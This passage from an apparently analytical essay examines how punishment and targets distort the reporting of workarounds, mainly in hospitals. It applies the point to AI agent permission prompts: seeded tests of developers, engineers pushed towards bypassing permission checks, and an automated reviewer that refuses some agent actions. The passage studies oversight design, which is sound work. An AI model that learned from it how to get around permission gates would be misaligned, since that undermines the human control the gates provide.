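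Anthropic's experiment can't show whether seeding trains people as well as measuring them, because each tester saw only one swapped command. A better experiment would randomly assign teams to frequent tests, rare tests or none for several weeks, then give everyone the same kind of unfamiliar dangerous request. If the frequently tested teams caught more of these requests, the tests would have trained them.

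### Punishment, targets and repairs

Once people know that managers are looking for workarounds, they may change what they record instead of what they do. A nurse who can lose a licence over an override, as RaDonda Vaught did, has a reason to choose a workaround that won't be recorded as an override. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, mentions a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Punishment could therefore make workarounds harder to find while the log appears to improve.

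Targets create a similar problem without any threat of punishment. Some employees split purchases to stay under a price limit they know about. Developers required to spend at least ten seconds on each prompt could likewise wait without reading it, and developers rewarded for refusals could refuse a few harmless commands each day. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also warn that monitoring approvals is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reporting seeded-test results by team, without individual names, would reduce the incentive to hide or cheat but make it harder to help someone who is struggling.

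Some evidence suggests that people will explain their mistakes when an interviewer doesn't accuse them. Adelman's group telephoned clinicians soon after they had placed orders for the wrong patient. Interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the errors, according to Spector and colleagues, and only 10.6% came from clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, which researchers had believed was the main cause. The group didn't conduct punitive interviews for comparison, so the results don't show how much the gentle approach contributed. But a log of cancelled orders could not have revealed the interruptions, and a hospital that relied on the old explanation would have redesigned the list.

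Protecting people from blame isn't enough if nobody acts on what they report. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed had stopped suggesting changes partly for this reason. The workarounds Beerepoot and colleagues found in the logs often had a specific fix. For example, nurses entered vital signs late because there weren't enough portable computers around 9 am, so the hospital could buy more or spread the deadlines over the day.

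Sometimes the workaround is better than the rule. At the same hospital, staff screened some patients for malnutrition before formal admission, which saved ward nurses time. The researchers saw no obvious drawback and suggested making it standard practice. A manager who checked only for screenings after admission would have counted these patients as missed. The title of an earlier paper by Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018), *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, lists four ways a hospital can respond to a workaround, none of which is discipline.

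Disciplining the person who started a workaround may not stop it. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) found that healthcare workers seem to adopt workarounds because they each need one, not because they copy a colleague. If so, the next person who meets the same obstacle will find a way around it too.

Removing the cause of a problem can measurably reduce it. Adelman's group used retract-and-reorder to show that wrong-patient orders were more common in newborn intensive care than in general children's wards. These orders fell significantly after a targeted change, and work on the temporary names hospitals give newborns contributed to a national safety goal. Wrong-patient orders are errors rather than workarounds, but measuring, finding the cause, fixing it and measuring again would suit both.

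The software company Gusto is a less complete example involving agents. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were being pushed towards bypassing permission checks altogether. About 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one refusal by the automated reviewer, so the new gate is blocking some actions. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct, or how many engineers used bypass mode before and after the change, which an audit of permissions could have shown.
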